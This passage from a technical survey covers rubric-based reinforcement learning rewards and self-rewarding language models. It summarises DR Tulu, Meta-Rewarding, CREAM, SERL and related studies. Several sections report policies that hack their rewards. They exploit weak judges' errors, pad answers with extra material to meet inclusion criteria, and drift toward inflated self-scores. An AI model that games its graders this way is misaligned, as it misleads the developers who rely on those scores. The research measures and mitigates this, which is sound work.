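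*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used changing rubrics to train a model for "deep research", which involves searching the web and writing a long report with citations. Before training, a program runs a search for each question and gives the results to GPT-4.1, which writes a permanent set of criteria. During training, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's current reports on the question and the sources the policy found, then adds criteria for useful new information and for new faults. These criteria can catch, for example, a report that copies source text word for word to make its citations look accurate. To limit computation, the program drops any added criterion on which all the reports get the same score, since it cannot affect the update, and keeps those on which scores differ most.

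The resulting model, DR Tulu-8B, averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks for long reports, about level with OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. It had already reached 53.9 by imitating GPT-5's searches and reports. Most of the remaining gain does not depend on changing the rubrics, since keeping them fixed lowered the score by at most 2 points, although the gap grew as training went on. Basing the rubrics on search results also helped. In a shorter test with fixed rubrics, the average rose from 54.7 to 56.7 when they were based on search results and to 55.6 when they were not. The recipe does not require a strong judge. After 1,000 updates, the gain was 4.4 points when Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's starting model, wrote and applied the rubrics, compared with 5.7 when the GPT models did.

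### Research plans graded by the starting model

Research plans are harder to score because finding out whether a plan works can take months. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) takes its criteria from published papers. For each paper, one model wrote a research goal, 15 criteria and a reference plan, and a second model kept the 10 best criteria. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models use when they call software tools. Its criteria included that the method must work without human intervention and must determine when to stop revising. The model being trained is given only the goal, so it has to infer any requirements that the goal doesn't state.

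The policy was Qwen3-30B, and a frozen copy of the same model graded its plans. The grader had the criteria and the reference plan, which made grading easier than planning. For each criterion, it also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost, and counted the criterion as met only if it found no violation. Open models of this size tended to grade too leniently, so the researchers had the grader list the plan's weaknesses first. Plans had grown much longer in early runs, so any plan over 750 words lost a full point, equal to the maximum rubric score. The policy could still reason at any length before writing the plan.

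Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans the model wrote before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, spending 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and average ratings rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. These results are stronger evidence than another rubric score because the experts judged the plans as a whole. But the trained model's plans won only 36% of comparisons on feasibility and 44% on clarity of execution. Training had therefore made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. The experts also rated 84% of the extracted criteria as necessary for a good plan.

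The grader's scores did not reflect this. Its scores for efficiency in cost and effort kept rising, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used in training, fell. The two models' overall scores also began to diverge after about 120 updates. The researchers used the model from update 100, so the experts did not evaluate plans from longer training.

An experiment with a 4-billion-parameter policy and the 30-billion-parameter grader measured the effect of removing either the goal-specific criteria or the general guidelines. With the full method, the share of criteria that Claude marked as met rose from 12.0% to 29.7%. It reached 20.9% without the goal-specific criteria and 19.8% without the general guidelines.

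### Credit for criteria that the answer does not meet

A rubric score can rise because the answers improve, because the judge makes more mistakes in their favour, or because the rubric rewards the wrong things. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written criteria.

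Each subject had one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini (also used by Gunjal and colleagues), and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, applied the same rubrics to the same answers. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. In science, the weak judge gave undeserved credit on 20% of all criteria.

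The researchers used the panel's verdicts as the reference measure and checked them against human experts on a different set of answers. The panel members and the strong judge scored about 80 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The weak judge scored about 75. The panel therefore scores more accurately than the weak judge, but its members agree with the human experts no more than the strong judge does.

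To see what training was teaching the policy, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credit. Every 25 updates, they found the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. They then calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If the policy gains credit for criteria with a total weight of 20, and every panel member rejects criteria worth 8 of that, the rate is 40%. This measure is conservative because it excludes an undeserved credit if even one panel member makes the same mistake as the training judge.

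Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. By the end of the medical run, the three panel members unanimously judged about two-thirds of the newly rewarded material wrong. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. With the weak judge, the rate rose by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

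The same difference appeared on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 grades answers against physician-written criteria. The policy trained with the weak judge still improved at first, from 21.4% to 29.3% after 200 updates, but fell to 27.7% by update 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, then sorted the descriptions into three kinds of error. For example, a criterion might require an answer to explain that plasma volume rises more than red-cell mass in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood.

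- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement with several parts. It might give credit for the rise in plasma volume when the answer never mentions dilution.
- In 35%, it treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. An answer might mention only that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge might fill in the explanation itself.
- In 29%, it accepted a loose match. A remark that the body makes more blood in pregnancy is on the right topic but makes a different claim.

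The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have found more cases of the same weaknesses rather than new kinds. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how such weaknesses drive training, using a judge with deliberately planted biases.

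### A stopping signal from the policy

In the weak-judge runs, the training score was highest at or near the end, long after the panel's score had peaked, so it did not reveal the decline. Checking every criterion with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed a signal, the self-internalization gap, that needs no judge.

It compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in front of it. The policy first receives the question $x$ together with the rubric $C$ and writes ten answers. A program then measures how probable each of these answers would be if the policy had seen only the question:

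$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,C)}{|y|}\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. If each token is typically half as probable without the rubric, the gap is about −0.69. As the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would with it, the gap approaches zero.

This is useful because the policy followed the rubric much better when it could read it. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel scored answers written with the rubric between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while answers written without it never scored above 0.38. The rubric-guided answers were therefore a good and fairly steady target. Across the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 updates of each other.

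A developer could therefore stop training when the gap stops closing. The benefit was modest on the panel's measure: in the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while stopping at the highest training score lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The signal measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it cannot detect when the rubric itself is making the policy worse.

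### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

The strong-judge medical run had this problem. Its panel score kept improving and the gap kept closing until the end of the run. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three models on the panel compare answers from the trained and untrained policies to 500 questions, once with the rubrics and once without. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

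In the comparison without rubrics, the judges also rated particular qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training made the answers more complete but worse in every other respect. The overall rating fell in all four runs, though less with the stronger judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

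The verdict without rubrics is also a proxy, because no doctors compared the answers. The instructions told the judges to count false claims and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. The instructions also listed conciseness as one of five qualities. A judge with different instructions might have rated the longer answers higher. The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, so the direction of the result is better established than its size.

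Mahmoud and colleagues propose an explanation based on what rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check, and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a safety warning or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% was for accuracy or for leaving things out. Rubric writers can easily list what an answer should contain, but they can't list every way it could mislead or ramble. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding material, with little risk of a penalty.

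The answers changed as this account predicts. By weight, the share of inclusion criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and restraint criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average length nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For the same question, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false was no higher, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims.

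All this evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on rubrics with a different balance to see whether the damage disappeared. Length and the number of criteria met both rose during training, and two things that rise together will correlate even if neither causes the other. Each configuration was also run only once, so chance may have affected the details. To test their explanation, they suggest changing the weights, adding criteria for specific faults or updating the rubrics during training.

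### Changing how the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment on another possible cause, the weighted sum. Adding up the points lets an answer make up for a serious omission with easy extras. If telling a patient to call an ambulance and reminding her to drink water have the same weight, they earn the same reward, though the first requires medical judgement and the second almost none. The policy can therefore raise its score most easily by meeting the simple criteria.

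The researchers first checked this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording could change it. Adding an unnecessary, high-risk medical test did not lower the score.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured both its ordinary HealthBench score and its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. Training on the weighted sum raised the HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut the score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that case.

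The main alternative sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. In the gymnastics example, suppose the class and the advice on injuries form one group worth 8 points, and the false claim stands alone. The answer that scored 0.7 would now score 2/10, or 0.2, because it left out the advice on injuries. Under this rule, meeting one criterion raises the policy's expected score only to the extent that the policy is likely to meet the rest of the group. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

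| Reward | Physicians' agreed criteria | Ordinary HealthBench score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The fifth and sixth rows use exactly the same criteria as the second, so they show that the method of combining marks causes part of the damage. Answers 42% shorter were hardly any better, so length alone does not explain the damage. But the alternatives recovered only about a third to two-fifths of the loss. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, and its answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation may also apply, since the cancelling conditions,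 which penalise faults that the original criteria ignore, accounted for 2.3 points of ProRubric's score. Both measures again used a language model as judge.

Other developers have moved away from a plain sum. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, train a model to write interactive web applications and apply the rubric only to those that pass a series of checks. An application with an invalid format or faulty source code scores 0, and one that would fail when run scores 0.1. An application that passes starts from a score of 1 and loses points for each unmet requirement in the rubric, which people and language models developed together. Its score always stays above 0.2, so attractive design cannot make up for a program that does not run. The model's pass rate on MiniAppBench, a test of such applications, rose by 14.4 percentage points to 41.25%, though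 the training also gave extra weight to the parts of the code that caused failures. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the sum but leaves out a random selection of criteria at each update.

The effect of training on the weighted sum depends on the task. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that this training lowered the measure of appropriate answers by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, the criteria asked for derivations, so just naming an item earned nothing, but the policy could still gain points by adding correct material that nobody had requested. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing, but suggest that the policy may work new material into a piece instead of adding it at the end.

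## Models that judge their own answers

In the experiment on research plans, a frozen copy of the starting model graded the policy's work. In self-rewarding training, the policy grades its own answers, trains on those grades, and then grades the next batch with its updated weights. A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, whereas a policy that grades itself might judge better as its writing improves. Its grading mistakes, including any preference for its own writing style, might also carry over into the next round.

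### The original method

Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They started with Llama 2 70B, a model trained only to predict text, and had it imitate two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The first set had 3,200 human-written answers that people had ranked highly, and the second had 1,630 examples of grading. Open Assistant contains people's rankings but no written grades, so a model trained on the first set wrote a justification and a score out of 5 for each answer. The researchers kept the grades that put answers in the same order as the human rankings.

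Each round of self-rewarding then has five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, reads eight example questions and writes new ones.
2. The policy writes four answers to each new question.
3. The policy grades each answer three times, and a program averages the scores. The grading instructions offer one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair, unless all the averages are equal.
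5. DPO trains the policy on the pairs, and the updated policy starts the next round.

Suppose the policy scores one answer 4, 4 and 5 and another 3, 4 and 3. The averages are 4.33 and 3.33, so DPO makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. The rejected answers matter, since adding only high-scoring answers for the policy to imitate didn't help.

The loop still relied on two other models. A fixed model wrote the questions, and Claude 2 compared versions of the policy every 200 updates so that the researchers could decide when to stop.

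| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Judge's agreement with people (%) | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After imitation | 9.94 | 78.7 | 1,092 |
| After one self-rewarded round | 15.38 | 80.4 | 1,552 |
| After two self-rewarded rounds | 20.44 | 81.7 | 2,552 |

Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is the imitation stage, so only two used the model's own scores. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge and no correction for length. The answers more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to favour long answers, so some of the gain may not reflect better quality. The researchers also compared answers to 50 questions themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and, like GPT-4, rated the later versions higher.

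The middle column shows how often the model ranked two human-written answers in the same order as people had. The figure was 65.1% before the model was trained on the 1,630 grading examples, which added 13.6 points. Two rounds of self-rewarding added another 3. Those rounds included no new grading examples, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that the judge improved because grading is itself an instruction-following task. The wording of the grading prompt had a larger effect than either round. With another 5-point prompt, which described levels of quality instead of adding up points, the untrained judge's agreement fell from 65.1% to 26.6%. Agreement that far below half presumably means that the judge often gave both answers the same score.

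The training did little to improve the model's mathematics. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of 10, the average for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, while the average for other subjects rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with an answer key, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. One reason may be that the Open Assistant questions involve little reasoning. The researchers also conclude that their training mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

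### When a model judges better than it writes

Self-rewarding can work only if the policy can recognise better answers than it usually writes. This is plausible because a writer has to commit to one word after another, while a judge reads the finished text and can compare it with alternatives. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the resulting advantage the generation-verification gap and define it as

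$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

where $J(f)$ is the average quality of the answers that model $f$ writes, and $J(f_g)$ is their average quality after filtering or reweighting by model $g$'s scores. In self-rewarding, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 40 of them right, and then judges them itself. It accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 40% to 64%, a gap of 24 percentage points. If the model accepted half of each kind, it would reject 50 answers, but accuracy would stay at 40% and the gap would be zero. If it accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, the gap would be negative.

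A model that is already right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible on that question. In the example, the relative gap is 24/60, or 0.4.

A positive gap improves the policy only if the answers vary in quality, so that filtering can select the better ones. The policy must also learn to reproduce the filtered answers, and any shortfall reduces the gain. Measuring the policy after training can overstate the gain, because the policy may have learned only to use a format or length that scores well on a benchmark. The researchers therefore measure the gap before any update.

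The researchers measured the gap on GSM8K and the harder MATH, sampling 128 answers to each question and having the model judge each answer once. For small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every judging method, even though these models could solve some of the problems. Medium-sized and large models always had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. When the researchers used only the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct", some medium-sized models had no gap. With suitable judging methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

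When different models wrote and judged the answers in *Mind the Gap* (2024), the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger writer. A policy that improves during repeated training therefore makes its own judging task harder. In repeated self-improvement, the gap fell to about zero within a handful of rounds, and the answers became less varied. Larger models did not keep the gap longer. Most models had no gap at all on tasks that required looking up facts or reasoning beyond their ability. *The Future of Facts* (2026) extends this work by tracing the gap for factual knowledge.

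All these measurements need a trustworthy value for $J$, which an answer key provides. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) also defines the gap in terms of correctness. The gap exists when the answer a verifier picks from several is correct more often than a single answer. To measure the gap for advice or criticism, researchers would need human ratings or another reference measure. Without one, nothing in the loop shows that the gap has closed. Even after it closes, the policy still scores some answers higher than others, and the program still forms pairs for DPO to train on.

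### Training the judge

The original method trains the policy only to write better answers, so any improvement in judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. The same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes answers, grades them, and then compares its own gradings as a "meta-judge".

In each of four rounds, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 questions and grades every answer 11 times. For each question, a program picks the answer whose scores vary most, since the judge is least certain about it. The meta-judge compares the written verdicts on that answer in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The program converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and makes a DPO pair from the highest- and lowest-rated verdicts. The model trains on these pairs as well as on pairs of answers.

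The method also limits the length of answers. If the best and worst answers score 4.8 and 3.8, then with a setting of 0.4 the program treats every score from 4.4 up as equally good and every score up to 4.2 as equally bad. It then picks the shortest good answer and the longest bad one. An answer scoring 4.3 falls between the ranges, so the program cannot pick it.

The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Fine-tuning on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples, before any self-rewarding, accounted for 2.6 points of the gain. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same length limit reached 35.5%, so training the judge added about 4 points. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, the model scored 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. In the first round, using an outside reward model with 34 billion parameters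 gave worse results than using the model's own judgments, perhaps because the outside model favoured long answers.

The judge itself improved less clearly. The final judge agreed with GPT-4's rankings of answer pairs 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% after ordinary self-rewarding and 56.0% for the original Llama model. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last.

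Training also made the meta-judge seriously biased toward higher scores. When two verdicts on the same answer gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time at first and 97.7% of the time after one round of training. It also became much more likely to choose whichever verdict came first. The judge learned from these choices, and after two rounds its average score for answers from the original Llama model had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7. The original model had not changed, so the rise reflects more lenient scoring rather than better answers.

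Because scores cannot exceed 5, this inflation pushes the scores of good and mediocre answers closer together. The judge partly offset this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it was instructed to give whole points. The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds and list its biases as a barrier to further progress.

### Judging one step at a time

A single score for a long solution gives little information about where the reasoning went wrong. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge of mathematics. GPT-4o's agreement with human evaluation was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two possible next steps.

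The policy builds a solution step by step. It writes six candidates for the next step, compares them in pairs, and continues with the one that wins most often. The best and worst candidates become a DPO pair. If all six have the same number of wins, the program goes back a step. Because DPO trains on single steps instead of whole solutions, it doesn't reinforce a bad step just because the rest of the solution is good.

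The researchers trained two Qwen2.5-Math models for three self-rewarded rounds and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks with answer keys. The figures are average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 7B, before | 7B, after | 72B, before | 72B, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 51.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| Judging each step | 51.3 | 55.7 | 55.9 | 60.6 |

These results don't depend on a model judging the answers, but two of the benchmarks, the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competition tests, are very small. Eight more correct answers on those two tests account for about four-fifths of the 72-billion-parameter model's average gain. On the much larger MATH benchmark, that model's accuracy rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%. The smaller model's gain there, from 69.5% to 73.3%, is more convincing.

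The method also started with strong outside supervision. OpenAI's o1 divided nearly 29,000 solutions into steps and wrote verdicts on pairs of steps. The researchers kept the verdicts that matched those of a separate reward model trained on labelled reasoning steps. After imitating about 4,000 of these verdicts, the smaller policy model judged steps with 92.8% accuracy. Three rounds of self-rewarding improved its solutions but not its judging, which was then 92.2% accurate. It's also unclear how well the method would work for advice or criticism, which may not divide into steps that a judge can assess before seeing the whole answer.

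### Contradictory verdicts

An answer can be scored in two ways using a model trained with DPO. The model can write a verdict, or a program can calculate the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability before DPO training. The derivation of DPO treats the logarithm of this ratio as an implicit reward. If the model judges quality consistently, both methods should usually give the same answer the higher score.

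Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the two methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as they would by chance. This was over three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with Mistral-7B. The methods disagreed almost as often on pairs the model had just trained on.

During each update, the proposed remedy obtains a preference between two answers from each method, averaging the written judge's preference over two prompts and both orders of the answers. If either method is more than 70% confident, a consistency loss moves the other towards it. Another term pushes both towards confident predictions, because otherwise they could agree by always giving each answer a 50% chance. DPO then trains only on the pairs where both methods choose the same answer.

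After three rounds, this method raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding left it at 10.7%, and training with a separate reward model raised it to 15.9%. Removing either the consistency loss or the selection of pairs in the last round lowered the win rate by a little over 2 points.

Zhou and colleagues also show that win rates can mislead when they aren't corrected for answer length. With a stronger starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, ordinary self-rewarding raised the raw win rate from 16.1% to 28.4%, a gain similar to that in the original study. The length-controlled rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% after one round but fell back to 24.0% after three, while the average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Most of the raw gain in this experiment therefore seems to come from longer answers. The original result with the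 70-billion-parameter model could still be sounder, because a larger model is likely to be a better judge.

Verdicts can also change from one round to the next. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, use such changes as a sign of doubt. Their models, with about 7 billion parameters, were too weak to write useful verdicts, and performance fell from the first round when they tried. CREAM therefore ranks answers by the implicit reward alone. The current model and the previous round's model each rank five answers to a question. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Five answers form ten pairs, so agreement on eight gives $\tau = 0.8-0.2 = 0.6$. A program rescales this to run from 0 to 1, as $(\tau+1)/2$, and averages it over all questions to get a consistency rate $C$. The loss is then

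$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+\succ y^-)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^-\succ y^+)$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the answers that the current model ranks best and worst. If $C$ is 0.8, the preferred order gets 80% of the weight and the reverse order 20%, which stops DPO from pushing the two answers' probabilities too far apart. If $C$ is 0.5, the loss is lowest when the model has no preference between them. Since CREAM uses one value of $C$ for a whole round, it reduces confidence in every pair equally and does not single out the doubtful ones.

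The table gives average accuracy on five question sets with answer keys, after two rounds.

| Training | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before self-rewarding | 80.2 | 49.4 |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 80.7 | 40.1 |
| CREAM | 83.4 | 50.5 |
| External reward model, helped by answer keys | 82.1 | 59.4 |

Under ordinary self-rewarding, Llama-3's consistency rate was 0.39 and then 0.46. A rate below 0.5 means successive models disagreed on more pairs than they agreed on. CREAM raised the rate to 0.73 and then 0.92, though a cautious update should change the rankings less anyway. For Llama-2, CREAM prevented a collapse but, by the external scores, missed about 9 points of possible improvement. Consistency can keep a weak judge from doing damage, but it can't supply knowledge the judge lacks or reveal a stable bias, since a judge with a stable bias will look perfectly consistent.

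### Contests instead of scores

A judge that scores answers one at a time has to apply the same standard to all of them, and it may give many of them the same score near the top of the scale. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares answers in pairs instead. The policy writes four answers, which form six pairs, and judges each pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is based on the share of its comparisons that it wins. This gives a usable ranking even when the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, since each then has one win and one loss against the other two.

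To control length, SERL counts a win only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and gives shorter winners more credit. A 100-word answer that beats a 110-word one counts as 1.1 wins, while the longer answer would count as about 0.9 if it won.

SERL also rewards the judge's verdicts. A verdict earns 1 if the answer it picks has the higher overall reward of the two, −1 if that answer has the lower reward, and 0 if the rewards are equal. GRPO then trains the policy on its answers and verdicts together, without a KL penalty. SERL therefore needs neither seed examples nor a meta-judge. But it rewards verdicts for agreeing with the judge's overall ranking, so if most verdicts share a bias, training reinforces that bias and penalises verdicts that go against it.

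The experiments used Qwen3-8B. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---:|
| None | 52.37 |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 51.29 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 54.73 |
| SERL without the judge's reward | 54.50 |
| SERL without swapping the order | 54.01 |
| SERL | 59.90 |

The judge's reward accounts for 5.4 of the 7.5 points gained. Without the swaps, the judge came to favour whichever answer was presented second. Average answer length fell from 3,100 to 3,017 characters, so longer answers don't explain the improvement. The comparison puts the two older methods at a disadvantage, because Ou and colleagues removed the seed examples that both normally depend on. SERL's answers also beat the original model's in 62.8% of comparisons on summaries and 61.5% on creative writing, counting each tie as half a win.

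### How far the evidence rests on other models

All these studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o to judge their main results on open-ended questions. Ou and colleagues tested their evaluator, GPT-4o, by having GPT-4 Turbo judge the summaries too, and the results were similar. But both judges come from OpenAI, and their agreement does not show that human readers would agree. A policy that learns to score well with one language model as judge may score well with others for the same reasons, whether or not those reasons are good.

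Tests with answer keys avoid this problem but measure something else. The consistency method of Zhou and colleagues more than doubled Mistral-7B's win rate, but accuracy on GSM8K went from 36.6% to 36.5%, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 60.0% to 59.7%. The researchers attribute this to small updates and to training questions unlike those in the tests. The result fits the idea that self-rewarding changes how a model presents what it knows more than what it knows or can work out. It would also fit if the policy had learned preferences that model judges share. Blind comparisons by people outside the project could help separate these explanations, but the original study's check on 50 questions is too small to do so.

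The win rates are not comparable across studies either. The original study's 20.44% is a raw rate for a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, whereas the much smaller Qwen3-8B had a length-corrected rate of 52.37% before any self-rewarding. Only the gain over each study's own starting model is evidence of how well the method works.

### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation of why repeated self-rewarding can be stable. Their reward is not a written verdict. It is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to its own answer:

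$$r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$$

With this reward, the exact solution of the usual objective, starting each round from the latest policy, is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r_t(x,y)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and $\beta=1$. Each round squares the probabilities and rescales them so they sum to 100%. The favoured answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether or not the answer is right. This process, called sharpening, makes the answers a model already favours more likely without adding knowledge.

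The theory measures the policy's initial uncertainty by

$$\kappa_0=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_0^*$ is the starting policy's most likely answer to question $x$. If that answer always has a probability of 0.5, $\kappa_0$ is 2, and if it always has a probability of 0.01, $\kappa_0$ is 100. For a single round with $n$ samples, Fu and colleagues prove that there are hard cases in which any such method leaves the top answer at 50% or less on a share of questions that grows with $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$. For $T$ rounds, they prove that, with high probability,

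$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt n},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The left-hand side is the share of questions on which the final policy gives its top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. The number $c$ is the lowest probability of any top answer in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap, in log-probability, between a top answer and the runner-up. The symbol $\lesssim$ means that the bound holds up to constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 samples per round and $c=0.01$, each extra round divides $B_T$, the term containing $\kappa_0$, by about 3.3 and leaves $A$ unchanged. The paper concludes that repetition lets a policy recover from a poor start.

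The result requires that the model class contain the ideal updated policy, that $\beta$ be at most about $1/\sqrt n$, and that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero in every round. The condition on $c$ makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. Because $c$ also covers the starting policy, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. The term that shrinks with repetition is therefore already no larger than the constant term after one round, and further rounds can at most halve the bound.

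Long answers are another difficulty, because the probability of one exact text is tiny. If every token in a 500-token answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. With $c$ that small, the bound is useful only if each round has more than $10^{22}$ samples. The theorem is therefore more informative about short answers than about advice or research plans.

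Most importantly, the guarantee covers only the policy's confidence, so a policy that becomes certain of a wrong answer still satisfies it. The guarantee also does not cover a model that grades its answers in writing, because the model can give a higher grade to an answer it rarely produces.

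## Rewards from confidence, agreement and games

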